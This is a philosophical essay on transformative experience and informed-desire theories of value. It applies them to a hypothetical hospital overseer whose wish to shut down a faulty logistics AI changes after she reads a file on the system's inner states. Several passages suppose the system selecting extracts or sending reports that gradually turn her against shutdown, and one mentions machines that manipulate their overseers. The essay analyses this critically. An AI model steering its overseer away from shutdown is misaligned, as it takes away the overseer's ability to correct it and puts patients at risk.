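In *Transformative Decisions*, Reuter and Messerli (2018) grant that nobody can know in advance what parenthood is like, but argue that the choice need not depend on knowing this. In their example, a woman deciding whether to have a child gives 40% of the weight to her partner's wishes, 35% to the cost, and 25% to what it would be like. Her partner is strongly in favor and the cost is neutral, so having a child scores 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575 and not having one scores 0.175. Even if parenthood turned out to be dreadful, the remaining 0.25 would only raise the score for not having a child to 0.425, so she can rank her options without knowing what parenthood is like.

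The unknown part is certain to block a ranking only if it carries at least half of the decision's weight. To see whether it does, Reuter and Messerli asked people online to rate six considerations for a hypothetical decision about having a child. Among the 53 respondents who weren't already parents, imagining what it would feel like received 17% of the total weight, less than the partner's wishes (20%) or the cost (19%). In a simulation based on each person's weights, the unknown part changed the outcome in about 35% of cases. These percentages are rough because the respondents weren't facing the decision and the simulation assumed that every other consideration counted entirely for or entirely against a child. Villiger disagrees with this approach and defends Paul's view that the unknown part can always outweigh the rest.

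Even if the woman can rank her options today, becoming a mother may change how much weight she gives each consideration. If she came to give 60% of the weight to what motherhood is like and 10% to her partner's wishes, the ranking could reverse. Reuter and Messerli's method uses only the weights she has now. They remark in a footnote that Paul doesn't discuss purely personal transformations at length.

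Their point has more force in a correction decision than in a decision about parenthood. Paul acknowledges that the problem she raises doesn't arise for someone who has a child only to get an heir or more help on the farm, since that person isn't choosing based on what parenthood will feel like. An overseer is closer to that person, because what it will be like for her to have shut the system down should count for very little beside the risk to patients. What halting is like for the system, or what dying is like for a patient, may count for a great deal, but there she is ignorant of someone else's experience, not of her own future.

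### Can a document transform its reader?

By Paul's account, no written file can teach someone what an unfamiliar experience is like. She borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, has read everything about color. When she first sees a red fire engine, she still learns something new. By the same reasoning, the file can't teach the overseer what halting is like for the system. Reading it therefore isn't epistemically transformative in Paul's sense, except trivially, because nobody knows what reading a particular file is like before reading it.

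Some critics think that Paul underrates the imagination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Nomy Arpaly says that we often fail to picture an experience because its details haven't occurred to us. For example, few people have noticed that a giraffe's coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach, but anyone can see it once somebody mentions it. On this view, a detailed file could teach an overseer much of what she would otherwise have had to experience. Ismael (2019) similarly argues in *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination* that Paul's strict definition gives her a strong conclusion but leaves out how people can educate their imaginations.

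Either way, the file could change what the overseer cares about. Chang (2015) points out in *Transformative Choices* that things other than experiences can transform people. Being fired from Apple may have changed Steve Jobs because of what happened to him, not because of how it felt. A pill that scrambled your brain would change who you are even if you felt nothing. Learning a fact can change someone in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts religious and political conversions among possible transformations, and these often result partly from books and arguments as well as from experiences.

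Crockett lists as an open question whether a personal transformation must follow an epistemic one. If it must, and if Paul is right about what writing can teach, a file alone could never change a reader's core preferences. An overseer who seemed to have changed after reading one would either have drawn on an earlier experience, such as her own pain, or only have learned some facts. The research on people and chatbots can't settle this, because it measured brief shifts in ratings and not changes in who people were. It is also doubtful whether the hospital overseer's change is large enough to count as a personal transformation, since she has come to care about one more thing and most new parents would say they had changed far more.

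If a file can be only personally transformative, the overseer can still assign values to the outcomes before she opens it. She can know in advance that she will probably value shutdown at −5 after reading it and leave the system on. She can write down her current and predicted utilities and work out which decision each set supports. But the two sets support different decisions, and no forecast of her future feelings can settle which set she should use.

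### Films, art and simulations

Aumann argues in *Art and the Limits of Imagination* that works of art can give people experiences as well as describe them. The opening of *Saving Private Ryan* recreates some of the sights and sounds of the Normandy landings, so viewers feel something of what the soldiers felt. A film needn't copy the original causes exactly, since frightening music can unsettle an audience much as a graveyard at night would. When a film can't supply a sensation, such as the smell of the sea, it can prompt viewers to remember it and show them how the familiar parts of the experience fit together.

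The overseer could therefore learn part of what the nurse went through from footage of the night the blood went to the wrong ward. The footage would leave out the smells and, more importantly, the fact that the nurse couldn't walk away or switch it off. Aumann adds that some burdens come from having to endure something day after day, which a ninety-minute film can't reproduce. A film also shows what an event was like for somebody else, but viewers often come away believing they know what it would be like for them.

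An overseer can learn much less about the machine from footage. A viewer can imagine an unfamiliar experience by combining familiar parts only if she has experienced those parts. Aumann agrees with Paul that even the best art can't show a person born deaf what a cochlear implant would be like. If a scheduling program feels anything when someone halts it, nobody knows whether humans have experienced the parts that make up that feeling. A film that played a scream each time a process stopped would make the overseer feel something, but the director would have chosen the scream, and it would show her only what human distress is like, which she already knows.

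Art can also change values directly. Aumann (2022), in *Art and Transformation*, argues that it can help people imagine unfamiliar ways of living and attract them to values they currently reject, and so inspire transformations in Paul's full sense. He considers this power dangerous because not every transformation is for the better. An accurate film of the ward could help the overseer understand the harm better and also make her care about it more than that understanding warrants. She would find it hard to tell these effects apart by introspection, because the same images would produce both at the same time.

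### Exposure that nobody chose

Paul writes mostly about people who decide whether to be transformed, but an overseer often doesn't get to decide. The nurse walks into the overseer's office and starts talking, or a monitoring screen plays the footage along with an alert. Chang notes that an event can transform someone whether or not she chose it, and many of life's largest transformations, such as bereavement and serious illness, are unchosen. Someone who has already changed can no longer decide whether to agree to the change, so she has to decide what to do with the values she now has.

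*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) applies Ullmann-Margalit's terms to this kind of case. A person *opts* when she confronts a momentous choice as her own, *converts* when something sweeps her into a new outlook, and *drifts* when she gets there through inertia. The terms describe how she reached the outcome, not whether it is good, since a person can drift into a happy life. Ji worries that AI systems can make people seem to opt when they are drifting, because the systems have already determined which futures look realistic.

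An overseer's values could drift gradually. Suppose that the hospital's system sends her an accurate monthly report on its inner states, and that each report lowers the utility she gives to shutdown by 0.25, starting from 0. The utility of leaving the system on stays at −2. After eight reports she is indifferent, and after the ninth she would leave it running. Each report changed her values only slightly, so she never had an occasion to ask whether she wanted to become someone who would decide differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes love in similar terms. Neither coffee with a new acquaintance nor the dinner that follows transforms anyone, but decades later the two people have changed beyond what either could have imagined.

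An overseer who can refuse the exposure may have a right to do so. In *Don't Tell Me to Change*, Silver argues that people may decline transformative experiences because they are entitled to author their own lives. He also thinks that morality may sometimes require the change, and that a person who complies may wrong herself. His argument gives an overseer some protection as a private person but less in her job, where refusing to hear how a patient died may be a failure of duty. A judge can't refuse to look at evidence on the grounds that it might change who she is, though she may reasonably ask whether she needs to see it in color.

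### Previewing the later self

If the problem is that the earlier overseer can't see things as the later one will, a preview might help. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, built something like one for young adults facing real decisions, such as whether to go to graduate school or take a job. Each of the 192 participants named two options. A language model then wrote memories for an imagined future self who had taken one of the paths, and the participant talked for 7 to 10 minutes with an avatar that had their own voice and their own face aged by 30 years. Some met a future self for one option, some met one for each, and some also met a third, for an option the system had generated. A control group thought the decision over without an avatar.

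| Group | Changed their choice | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Met only the Option A self | 7 of 38 moved to A | 3 of 37 moved to A |
| Met both selves | 13 of 38 moved to either | 4 of 37 moved to either |
| Met a third self as well | 8 of 40 chose the new option | 1 of 37 chose a new option |

The evidence that a single avatar pulled people towards its own path is weak. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report p = 0.068 for Option A, and a two-sided Fisher's exact test on the counts in the table gives about 0.31. The other two differences are larger and more convincing. Meeting both selves made people about three times as likely to change their minds as thinking alone did, so a balanced presentation can influence people without pushing them in one direction.

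These previews couldn't have shown anyone a transformed self, though. The model built each future self from the participant's current goals and values, and its instructions called for every path to turn out well. A participant who would have come to despise those goals would still have met an older self living by them. The researchers recorded people's intentions straight after the conversation, but not whether their values had changed or what they eventually did. The avatars had no larger effect than thinking alone on the psychological measures the study took, such as how connected people felt to their future selves.

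A preview for the hospital overseer would have another problem. Suppose an avatar of her later self tells her only that she will value shutdown at −5 and leave the system on. She can judge this forecast by her current values, but it gives her no reason to think her later self is right. If the avatar explains what it read in enough detail for the −5 to make sense to her, the explanation may change her values just as the file would have.

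Reading a small part of the file first is better for the overseer than having to choose between all of it and none. Suppose that one extract lowers her utility for shutdown from 0 to −1. Leaving the system on is still worth −2, so she would still shut it down, but now she has some idea of what the concern is like and can ask whether she wants more of it. However, the first extract has already changed her values by the time she decides whether to read the second. If each extract lowers the utility by another 1, the second leaves her indifferent and the third reverses her decision, and at no point has anyone with the original values approved the whole change. Whoever chooses the extracts also has much control over where she stops, which is a serious problem if the system she may shut down chooses them.

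## Does an informed verdict keep its authority if the information changes the judge?

The informed-verdict test depends on an old idea in moral philosophy, that what people want deserves more authority when they know more. Philosophers have used this idea to define what is good for a person. Critics have asked what happens when learning also changes the person, and most of their objections apply to an AI overseer whose values change when it reads a file.

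### Why informed desires carry weight

On the simplest desire-based view, something is good for a person if she wants it. Bernard Williams's example of a man who wants to drink a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin shows the problem with this view. Many philosophers have therefore asked what people would want if they knew the facts. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post that crazy88 co-wrote on the forum LessWrong, traces the idea to 1874, when Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's future good as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him.

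Richard Brandt turned the idea into a procedure in 1979. A person takes a desire and repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at moments when they can affect it. Brandt counts the desire as rational if it would survive this, and otherwise as dependent on not facing the facts. The hospital overseer went through something similar when reading the file, and stopped being indifferent to the system's inner states.

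*Full-information accounts* hold that what is good for a person is what he would want for himself if he were fully informed. But what an informed person wants for himself can be a poor guide for his uninformed self. Someone who wants to see a film has reason to look up the times, but a fully informed version of him already knows them and has no wish to look them up. Peter Railton's 1986 version deals with this by making the informed self an adviser. On his view, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning.

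It isn't obvious why a better-informed person's wants should count for more. The philosopher David Enoch raises this problem by comparing wants to a watch. People change a watch's battery so that it shows the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. But if a person's wants determine what is good for her, they have no independent standard to match, so there seems to be no reason to improve them before consulting them.

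Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that there is an independent fact to get right, which is what the option would be like. A desire based on a false picture is in a sense not a desire for the option as it is. Sobel compares this to a careful ice-cream tasting. The testers can cleanse the taster's palate between flavours, keep her equally hungry and vary the order without any prior view about which flavour she ought to prefer.

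Sobel's answer gives the overseer's later verdict some claim to authority, provided the file helped her understand more accurately what halting the system involves. His answer is less helpful when two accurate accounts of the same choice lead her to want different things.

### One formula for both

Let *S* be a person as she is now, *I* the full information, and *T(S, I)* the person she would be after taking it in. A full-information account of Railton's kind is then:

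*x* is good for *S* if and only if *T(S, I)*, considering *S*'s situation, would want *S* to want *x*.

The informed-verdict test has the same form:

An influence that leads *S* to a decision *d* is legitimate if and only if *T(S, I)* would endorse *d*.

When the overseer learns that the inspection report was forged, only her beliefs change, so *T(S, I)* is the same judge with a better estimate. But after she reads the file, *T(S, I)* is a judge with different values, and those values determine the verdict. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of change.

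In a comment on the LessWrong post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, describes a version that does separate them. An AI would model how a person decides, replace the person's picture of the world with its own more accurate one, and rerun the decision. The AI would then know to give water to someone who reaches for a glass of bleach by mistake. Applied to the hospital, this method keeps the overseer's utilities at 0, +10 and −30 and returns the earlier verdict. But it works only if the AI can distinguish the person's beliefs from their values, which it often can't do from their choices alone. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a faithful model of human decisions would be very messy.

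Some objections to full-information accounts apply less strongly here than others. Those accounts concern a person's own good, while an overseer decides on behalf of patients. A definition of the good has to be right in every case, as crazy88 and a co-author point out, whereas a method for finding out what someone values can tolerate some error. The informed-verdict test is a method, so a few odd results wouldn't refute it. It would be a more serious problem if its results depended on something that plainly shouldn't matter.

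### An adviser with different concerns

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a fully informed version of a person may be too different from her for its wants to bind her. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, gives the example of someone who freely tells her friends their faults. To understand fully how much this hurts them, her informed self would have to empathise with them. If she has no empathy, she may not care what that self wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie on the advice of an imaginary version of himself who is obsessed with it.

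Suppose someone tells the hospital overseer, before she opens the file, that reading it would make her want to keep the system on. Like the chocolate-hater, she could answer that a person more tender towards machines would want that, and she is not that person. But the comparison is imperfect, because the chocolate-hater isn't missing anything about chocolate, and it is disputed whether the overseer is missing something about halting the system.

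According to Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Rosati wasn't sure how much this argument proves. She allows that the informed self can have authority if its standpoint addresses the concerns that led the person to seek it. That condition is useful in the hospital case because it depends on why the overseer asked for more information. If she wanted to protect patients, the file doesn't address her concern, because it contains nothing about faults. If she wanted to avoid doing wrong to anyone or anything, it does. An overseer who asks "is there anything else I should know?" may not have decided which she means, and then Rosati's condition doesn't settle whether her informed verdict has authority.

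Don Loeb, also in 1995, doubted that more information gives a person better motives. A fact can change what someone wants without giving her any reason for the change. A surgeon who pictured every cut with perfect vividness might be unable to operate, but that would not mean the patient was better off without the operation. Brandt's procedure would count the surgeon's willingness to operate as a desire that the facts would remove.

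More knowledge can make someone a worse judge. David Sobel imagined an adviser who has experienced lives far richer than ours. She might see an ordinary human life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. She has no false beliefs, but the contrast has spoiled her judgement. Yudkowsky gives a cruder case. If he were addicted to heroin, he would know exactly what it is like and think taking it was an excellent idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give it to him. He suggests that his current values should judge his possible future experiences, including whether he should acquire the new desires that come with them.

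Reading the file differs from taking heroin because the overseer can reread the file and ask whether her concern for the machine makes sense to her. Heroin would create a craving in almost anyone, whatever they thought about it. But her approval of her concern could still be a product of what she read, as the vampires' enthusiasm for being vampires could be a product of becoming vampires.

*Against utilitarianism*, gwern's summary of this debate, reports that Loeb also worried about when the learning stops. Learning enough to judge one's possible lives could take many lifetimes, and the judgement might keep changing as new information arrived. If a person's good depended only on the science of her own day, it would vary with her date of birth, which seems wrong. An overseer has a similar problem, because research on whether machines can feel may change next year.

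gwern replies that Loeb and Sobel both give an ideal adviser human weaknesses it needn't have. A sufficiently powerful mind wouldn't run out of time or go mad from knowing too much. That reply may rescue the theory, but it makes Rosati's problem worse. The more an AI idealises the overseer in order to predict her informed verdict, the less the result resembles anyone the hospital appointed.

### Two true accounts in two orders

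Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that such accounts are unworkable because nobody can hold every relevant experience in view at once. It claims that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can make a person unable to experience another without bias. Sobel later gives the example of a first kiss. Someone who has already had many kisses can't find out what any of the later ones would have been like as the first.

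A judge who is given all the experiences can either remember each one as she goes on to the next, or forget each one before the next begins and recover all the memories at the end.

Under the sequential method, the order in which the overseer sees information matters, and this can be a problem for a hospital with only two items to show her. Suppose she starts with the original utilities and a credence of 0.3 that the system is defective. She will see both the file on the system's inner states and footage of the night the blood went to the wrong ward. On its own, the file lowers her utility for shutdown by 5. On its own, the footage lowers her utility for running a defective system by 20, from −30 to −50. Neither contains new information about how often the system fails.

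Now suppose that whichever item she sees first reduces the other's effect to a fifth of normal. If she watches the footage of the patient dying first, she finds the machine's distress rather trivial. If she reads the file first, she already thinks of the decision as a balance between two harms when she watches the footage, and the death moves her less.

| | File, then footage | Footage, then file |
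|---|---|---|
| Credence in a defect | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Utility of shutdown | −5 | −1 |
| Running, if sound | +10 | +10 |
| Running, if defective | −34 | −50 |
| Running, expected | −3.2 | −8 |
| Decision | Leave running | Shut down |

The overseer ends up with the same total information in both columns but makes opposite decisions. Each decision passes the informed-verdict test, because the fully informed overseer endorses it. Armstrong's valet could sway the billionaire with photographs because the billionaire had no time to look at them all. Here the overseer looks at everything, and whoever chooses the order in which she sees it still controls her decision.

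The factor of one fifth is an assumption, but any factor below one half gives the same result. Suppose the later item keeps a share *k* of its normal effect. If she sees the file first, shutdown is worth −5 and running is worth −2 − 6*k*, so she leaves the system on when *k* is below one half. If she sees the footage first, shutdown is worth −5*k* and running is worth −8, so she shuts it down whatever *k* is. If both items keep their full effect, shutdown is worth −5 and running is worth −8 in either order, so she shuts it down both times.

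Ordinary evidence behaves like that last case. A rational person updates her credences by multiplying the odds by the strength of each piece of evidence, and multiplication gives the same answer in any order. If one report triples the odds of a defect and another halves them, the odds end up 1.5 times what they were, whichever report arrives first. So if the order of two true reports affects a rational overseer's final decision, something other than her credences has changed.

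The ice-cream testers deal with order effects by varying the order and cleaning the palate. Toothpaste affects the taste of the first spoonful, but the effect wears off and the tester can try again. An overseer could likewise wait a week and go through both items again in the opposite order. If her utilities settled at the same numbers either way, the order effect would have been temporary, and those numbers would have a good claim to be her informed values. If reading the file first had permanently changed how she sees the footage, repeating the test could reveal the change but not undo it.

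Having the overseer forget each item before she sees the next may only postpone the difficulty. Taken separately, the file would lead her to leave the system on and the footage would lead her to shut it down. If both memories then returned with their full force, she would shut it down, at −5 against −8. But Sobel objects that remembering an experience from a different outlook may be very unlike having it. Her memory of the file may no longer support a −5 once she also remembers the patient, so the colouring may simply happen at recall. He adds that the process might drive the judge insane, which is a more serious worry for someone recalling thousands of lives than for someone recalling a file and a film.

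Sobel also raises an objection that crazy88 and a co-author call "too many voices". A person's outlook changes over her life, so she has an informed self for each moment, and these selves may give conflicting advice. Choosing one of them looks arbitrary, combining them requires some way to weigh them, and assuming they all agree is a large claim that needs its own defence. The post suggests an idea from Nick Bostrom, a parliament in which the person's possible selves vote and trade. In the hospital example, a parliament with one member who saw the file first and one who saw the footage first would tie. Breaking the tie would require comparing the 1.8 units the file-first self loses through shutdown with the 7 units the footage-first self loses by leaving the system on. That comparison assumes the two selves' numbers are on the same scale.

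### Keeping the person's own ideals

Philosophers still defend accounts of this kind. Fumagalli (2025) does so in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, and Sobel, despite his earlier criticisms, wrote in 2009 that informed-desire accounts remained the most plausible available. The defenders' replies differ in how much they help with a correction decision.

Rosati objected that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, even though her ideals about what kind of person to be may conflict with them. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) answers by counting those ideals among her current motives. If a smoker wants a cigarette and also wants to be a non-smoker, both desires count, and information can strengthen her ideal without making her a different person.

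This helps if the overseer had a relevant ideal before she read the file. Perhaps she has always wanted to be someone who takes suffering seriously wherever it occurs. The −5 then reflects an ideal she already held, and the later verdict is still her own. Or she may have thought of herself as a steward who keeps her sympathies out of decisions about patients, in which case the file led her away from her ideal. Many people hold both ideals and have never had to rank them. A long enough file might also change the ideals themselves.

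Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, starts from the similar idea that the standards for judging how well someone's life goes must not be completely alien to her own ends. Noggle gives special weight to desires a person strongly identifies with. Enoch's challenge applies here too, because someone has to explain why those desires count and the person's other desires don't. A fair explanation in the overseer's case is that the hospital relied partly on the ideals she brought to the job when it gave her authority over the system.

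Beaulieu also argues that information changes a person's motives for the better. This is harder to accept in the case of the file. Being told was a loss by the overseer's earlier values and a gain by her later ones, so saying that the change did her good already favors her later values.

### Letting in only what the adviser can justify

Shemmer argues that the informed self, as adviser, may want something for the actual self only if it would be rational for her to adopt that want on learning of the advice. The adviser must be able to justify the want to her, or at least to somebody she reasonably trusts. On a literal reading of Railton, the informed self wants the actual self to have a new desire right now. But a desire with no connection to anything she knew or planned would be a kind of breakdown, and no reasonable adviser would wish that on her. If the adviser instead imagines her having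 all the same information, she has become the informed self, and the distinction between them disappears.

The informed verdict easily keeps its authority in the case of the man with the petrol, because he wants to live and anyone can check what is in the glass. Shemmer's harder case is an informed self who has undergone a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require. The convert would like his earlier self to follow, but can offer no reason that the earlier self would recognise. The same problem arises with an adviser who has tasted vanilla ice cream and now prefers it to chocolate. Her experience caused her preference, but it doesn't justify the same preference in anyone else unless it connects with something the actual self already wants or ought to want.

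Under this rule, the later verdict stands only if the file changed the overseer's beliefs and not her values. If it only made her think suffering more likely, her informed self can show the evidence to her earlier self, who will see why the values she already held now favour leaving the system on. If the file changed her values, her informed self resembles the convert, and the advice to leave the system on must be set aside.

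Shemmer also excludes advice based on experiences that nobody else could verify even in principle. Engineers can check which states the system enters when someone halts it, but not whether those states feel like anything. The rule therefore lets the overseer use the file's engineering findings as evidence, but it doesn't let an adviser rely on a private conviction that they understand what the machine experiences.

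The rule also makes the verdict independent of the order in which the overseer receives information, an advantage Shemmer doesn't discuss. In the footage example, neither item gave her facts that would change her decision given her existing utilities. In either order, she still values shutdown at 0 and running at −2, so she shuts the system down. The rule admits only changes that come from combining facts with aims she already had, and rational updating on facts doesn't depend on their order.

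Shemmer illustrates a drawback of this rule with a bigot whose informed self has spent two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man. The experience transforms the informed self, who wants the bigot to change too. Most people would agree that the bigot's life would go better if he did. But the bigot has no grounds for trusting the advice and would assume that his other self was bewitched or out of his mind, so Shemmer's rule excludes the advice. Shemmer thinks we must give up either this analysis of a person's good or some firm intuitions about it.

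The equivalent danger in the hospital is that the overseer's original values are bad. If she set the −30 for a defective system without caring much about elderly patients, the rule would discount an account that made her care, unless someone could derive that concern from other aims she had or should have had. Shemmer's argument depends heavily on the words "or should have had", and without a theory of which aims people ought to have, they can reopen the whole question. Still, this problem is less serious for a test of influence than for a definition of the good, because the rule needn't imply that the overseer's old values were right. It implies only that her new approval alone doesn't justify what changed them.

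### Asking for less than full information

Another reply is to require less than full information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options. An account that requires her to know only what she is *capable* of knowing might survive them. Rosati describes ordinary good conditions as those in which someone has the available information and is free of emotional distress. Williams had required only that a person have no false beliefs.

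These limits keep the theory from depending on impossible judges, but the overseer isn't one. She can read one file and watch one recording, and she has no false beliefs in either column of the table. The condition about distress helps more. It would rule out a decision made minutes after the footage, and so deal with temporary effects on her judgment, but it doesn't address a lasting change in her values.

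One could also restrict her to *relevant* information. This is nearly neutral for judging how likely a defect is, since neither the file nor the footage bears on that. But what is relevant to the decision as a whole depends on her values. Before reading the file, she would say that the machine's inner states have nothing to do with whether to switch it off, and afterwards that they are among the most important facts in the case. Admitting only what she thought relevant before reading it would therefore choose her earlier verdict in advance.

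Anton Tupa argued in a 2006 thesis, which gwern summarises, that a judge could assess a life accurately by knowing the facts about it, without taking up its point of view. If the overseer could weigh the file and the footage in this detached way, the order in which she saw them wouldn't matter. She would also gain no new values, because by assumption the facts alone didn't change her decision. Like Shemmer's rule, detachment solves the order problem by keeping her earlier utilities.

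gwern's own answer is to let the judge make mistakes. Sobel requires a judge who never errs, and gwern thinks this requirement would defeat every moral theory. A bomb could go off when some computer program halts, and no general method can work out whether an arbitrary program will, so any agent following any ethical system could face a question it can't answer correctly. A commenter on gwern's summary adds that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, it may be reasonable to treat the two lives as incomparable.

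An overseer would then rely on the informed verdict only where every order of presentation leads to the same one. With the numbers in the table, an overseer who saw the file first would leave the system running if her credence in a defect was below about 0.34, while one who saw the footage first would do so only below about 0.18. Both would leave it on at a credence of 0.1 and shut it down at 0.5, so the informed-verdict test could still be used for those decisions without anyone settling which set of values was better. At 0.3 they would disagree, so the test gives no verdict, and the hospital still has to decide whether to leave the system running.

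## Whose verdict should govern, the earlier or the later?

The hospital's overseer wanted to shut the logistics system down until she read the file on its inner states, and now she wants to leave it running. Both verdicts rest on the same facts, so someone has to choose between the values behind them.

Philosophers have mostly discussed this choice in cases where people decide about their own lives, such as when a man tries to bind his older self or a patient leaves instructions in case she develops dementia. Their arguments only partly apply to an overseer, because she decides for other people.

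### Binding a later self

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that her husband is his corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

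Parfit thinks the Russian's wife might plausibly refuse him, although this conflicts with the usual view that a person of sound mind can always release us from a promise we made to him. On that view, you may ignore a smoker who begs for the cigarettes he made you promise to withhold, but only because addiction clouds his judgment. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary, but then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. Nothing clouds the middle-aged Russian's judgment, so his wife can refuse him only if she believes that, in some sense, he is no longer the man to whom she made the promise.

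Suppose that before opening the file, the overseer had told her deputy, "If I come back wanting to keep the system on, overrule me." On the usual view, she can withdraw this instruction the next morning. The deputy could hold her to it only by regarding her as a new person, which is far-fetched when she has only come to care about one more thing. Parfit accepts that there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins, and that people can be insincere about where they draw the line.

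The Russian's story also appeals partly because his ideals are generous. If a young landowner despised the peasants, feared that age would soften him, and made his wife promise to block any gift of land, few people would want her to keep that promise once he had come to pity them. Readers who side with the young socialist may do so because his values are better, and it may matter little that he held them first. So to prefer the overseer's earlier values, we need a reason to think that 0 is a better weight for shutdown than −5, or a reason that doesn't depend on which weight is better.

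### Advance directives

In an advance directive, a patient sets out how doctors should treat her if she loses the ability to decide. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) argues that a directive about dementia keeps its authority even if the patient later pleads for the treatment it forbids. He calls this *precedent autonomy*. He concludes that the main point of autonomy is to let people shape their lives by their own convictions, because we respect even choices that people know are bad for them, such as those of a smoker who wishes she didn't smoke. A directive about dementia is a decision about the shape of a whole life, so respecting the patient's autonomy means following it. If we respected people's choices only because they usually know their own interests best, an old directive would have little weight, since people are poor judges of what they would want in circumstances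 they have never met.

Dworkin's test case is a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions. If the man asks for blood while competent, because he finds that he wants to live, Dworkin thinks doctors should give it to him, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. If he asks for blood after an accident has left him deranged, they should follow the document. An earlier decision binds only if the person didn't change his mind while he was still competent.

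The overseer still had the capacity for autonomy when she read the file, so Dworkin's argument for protecting earlier decisions favors her later verdict. A defender of the earlier verdict might cite Dworkin's view that choices radically discontinuous with a person's previous values may show that he has lost that capacity. But the overseer has gained one concern and kept her others. For an earlier decision to govern, Dworkin also requires that the person actually made it with the present circumstances in mind. The overseer had decided to shut the system down, but she had never decided what to do if a detailed account of shutdown made her care about the system.

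Critics doubt that the earlier self should prevail, even in dementia. Dworkin's best-known example is Margo, a carefree and cheerful woman with Alzheimer's disease whose earlier directive refuses life-prolonging treatment. If she catches pneumonia, her doctors must decide whether to give her antibiotics. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* explains that Dworkin separates her *experiential* interests, in how her life feels, from her *critical* interests, in what makes it a good life. He thinks ignoring her directive would be crueler than following it.

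The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Advance Care Planning*, she adds that people tend to overestimate how much an illness will spoil their lives, and that negative stereotypes of dementia can affect their choices. A strict directive also takes away the chance to revise their preferences in a new situation. She describes this as potential discrimination against the later self. *Advance decisions in dementia* likewise argues that patients with dementia keep some right to make present choices, because choosing gives them a sense of liberty.

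These objections are stronger in the overseer's case, because she has lost none of her abilities. She can remember being indifferent to the machine's states, explain why she was, and say what changed her mind, whereas her earlier self had held only one of the two views. Having held both views often makes someone a better judge, but not always. For example, a man in love remembers being indifferent, but his friends may still judge his partner's character better than he does.

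It would also be odd for the overseer to act on values she no longer holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a general form of this objection, which is that decisions can affect only the present and future, so it is unclear why past interests should guide them. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that respecting a person's autonomy means honoring only the desires she has now. If the overseer shuts the system down because of a view she has given up, she chooses an option that is 3 units worse than leaving it on by all her present values.

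A rule that earlier values win also has to specify which date's values count. The overseer's values on the day before she read the file had replaced those she held at 20, which had replaced those she held at 12, so the rule needs a reason to prefer one date over the others. The day the hospital appointed her is a natural choice, but it matters because the hospital gave her authority that day, not because it came before she read the file.

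### When no single preference survives

In *Whose Preferences?*, Paul argues that after some changes there is no single answer to what a person wants. Paul discusses Mrs. Black, who used to prefer no life-prolonging treatment if she could no longer recognize her friends and family. Dementia has since brought her to that point, and she is content and wants the treatment. Paul argues that no higher-order preference, meaning a preference about which of her preferences should win, stays the same throughout and could settle the conflict. On this view, her earlier and later selves each have preferences, but there is no temporally neutral fact about what Mrs. Black prefers.

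Paul concludes that the patient's family can't rely on the directive to learn what she wants, and shouldn't blame themselves if they can't reconcile her past and present wishes. This is a strong objection to using a directive as evidence of a patient's present wishes. It is weaker against Dworkin, who thinks the patient's earlier decision binds even though she now wants something else. Paul leaves open which self should decide.

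The overseer's case may be easier to settle than Mrs. Black's. The overseer may have wanted, both before and after reading the file, to judge the matter fairly and to protect patients from machines that manipulate their overseers. If so, she has a higher-order preference that survived the change in her values, and she can use it to examine that change.

### Being glad afterwards

The overseer might defend her later verdict by saying that she is glad she read the file. People often reason this way. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing between working on a paper and going to a movie. She works because she knows she will be glad tomorrow if she works tonight, and this seems a good reason.

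But a fourteen-year-old deciding whether to have a child now should wait until she is ready to be a mother, even though she would love the child and be glad she had him. Harman doesn't think this later gladness would be a mistake, since a mother may know that her life would have gone better if she had waited and still reasonably prefer the life that contains her child. Before the girl conceives, she has no child to love, so the same preference would be unreasonable.

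If you know that tomorrow, with better evidence and a clear head, you will think rain likely on Sunday, you should plausibly think so today, because a belief is meant to be true whenever someone holds it, and the truth about Sunday doesn't change overnight. But reasonable preferences can change without new evidence, because they depend partly on whom a person loves and what kind of person she has become. Harman therefore rejects the principle that we should now prefer whatever we expect to prefer later, even when our later preferences will be reasonable and at least as well informed.

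On this account, later approval is good evidence for a choice when the person approves because the choice was good. Harman, for example, would be glad to have worked on the paper because that was the better choice. Approval does not support the choice if it comes from misleading evidence, from attachment to someone, or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

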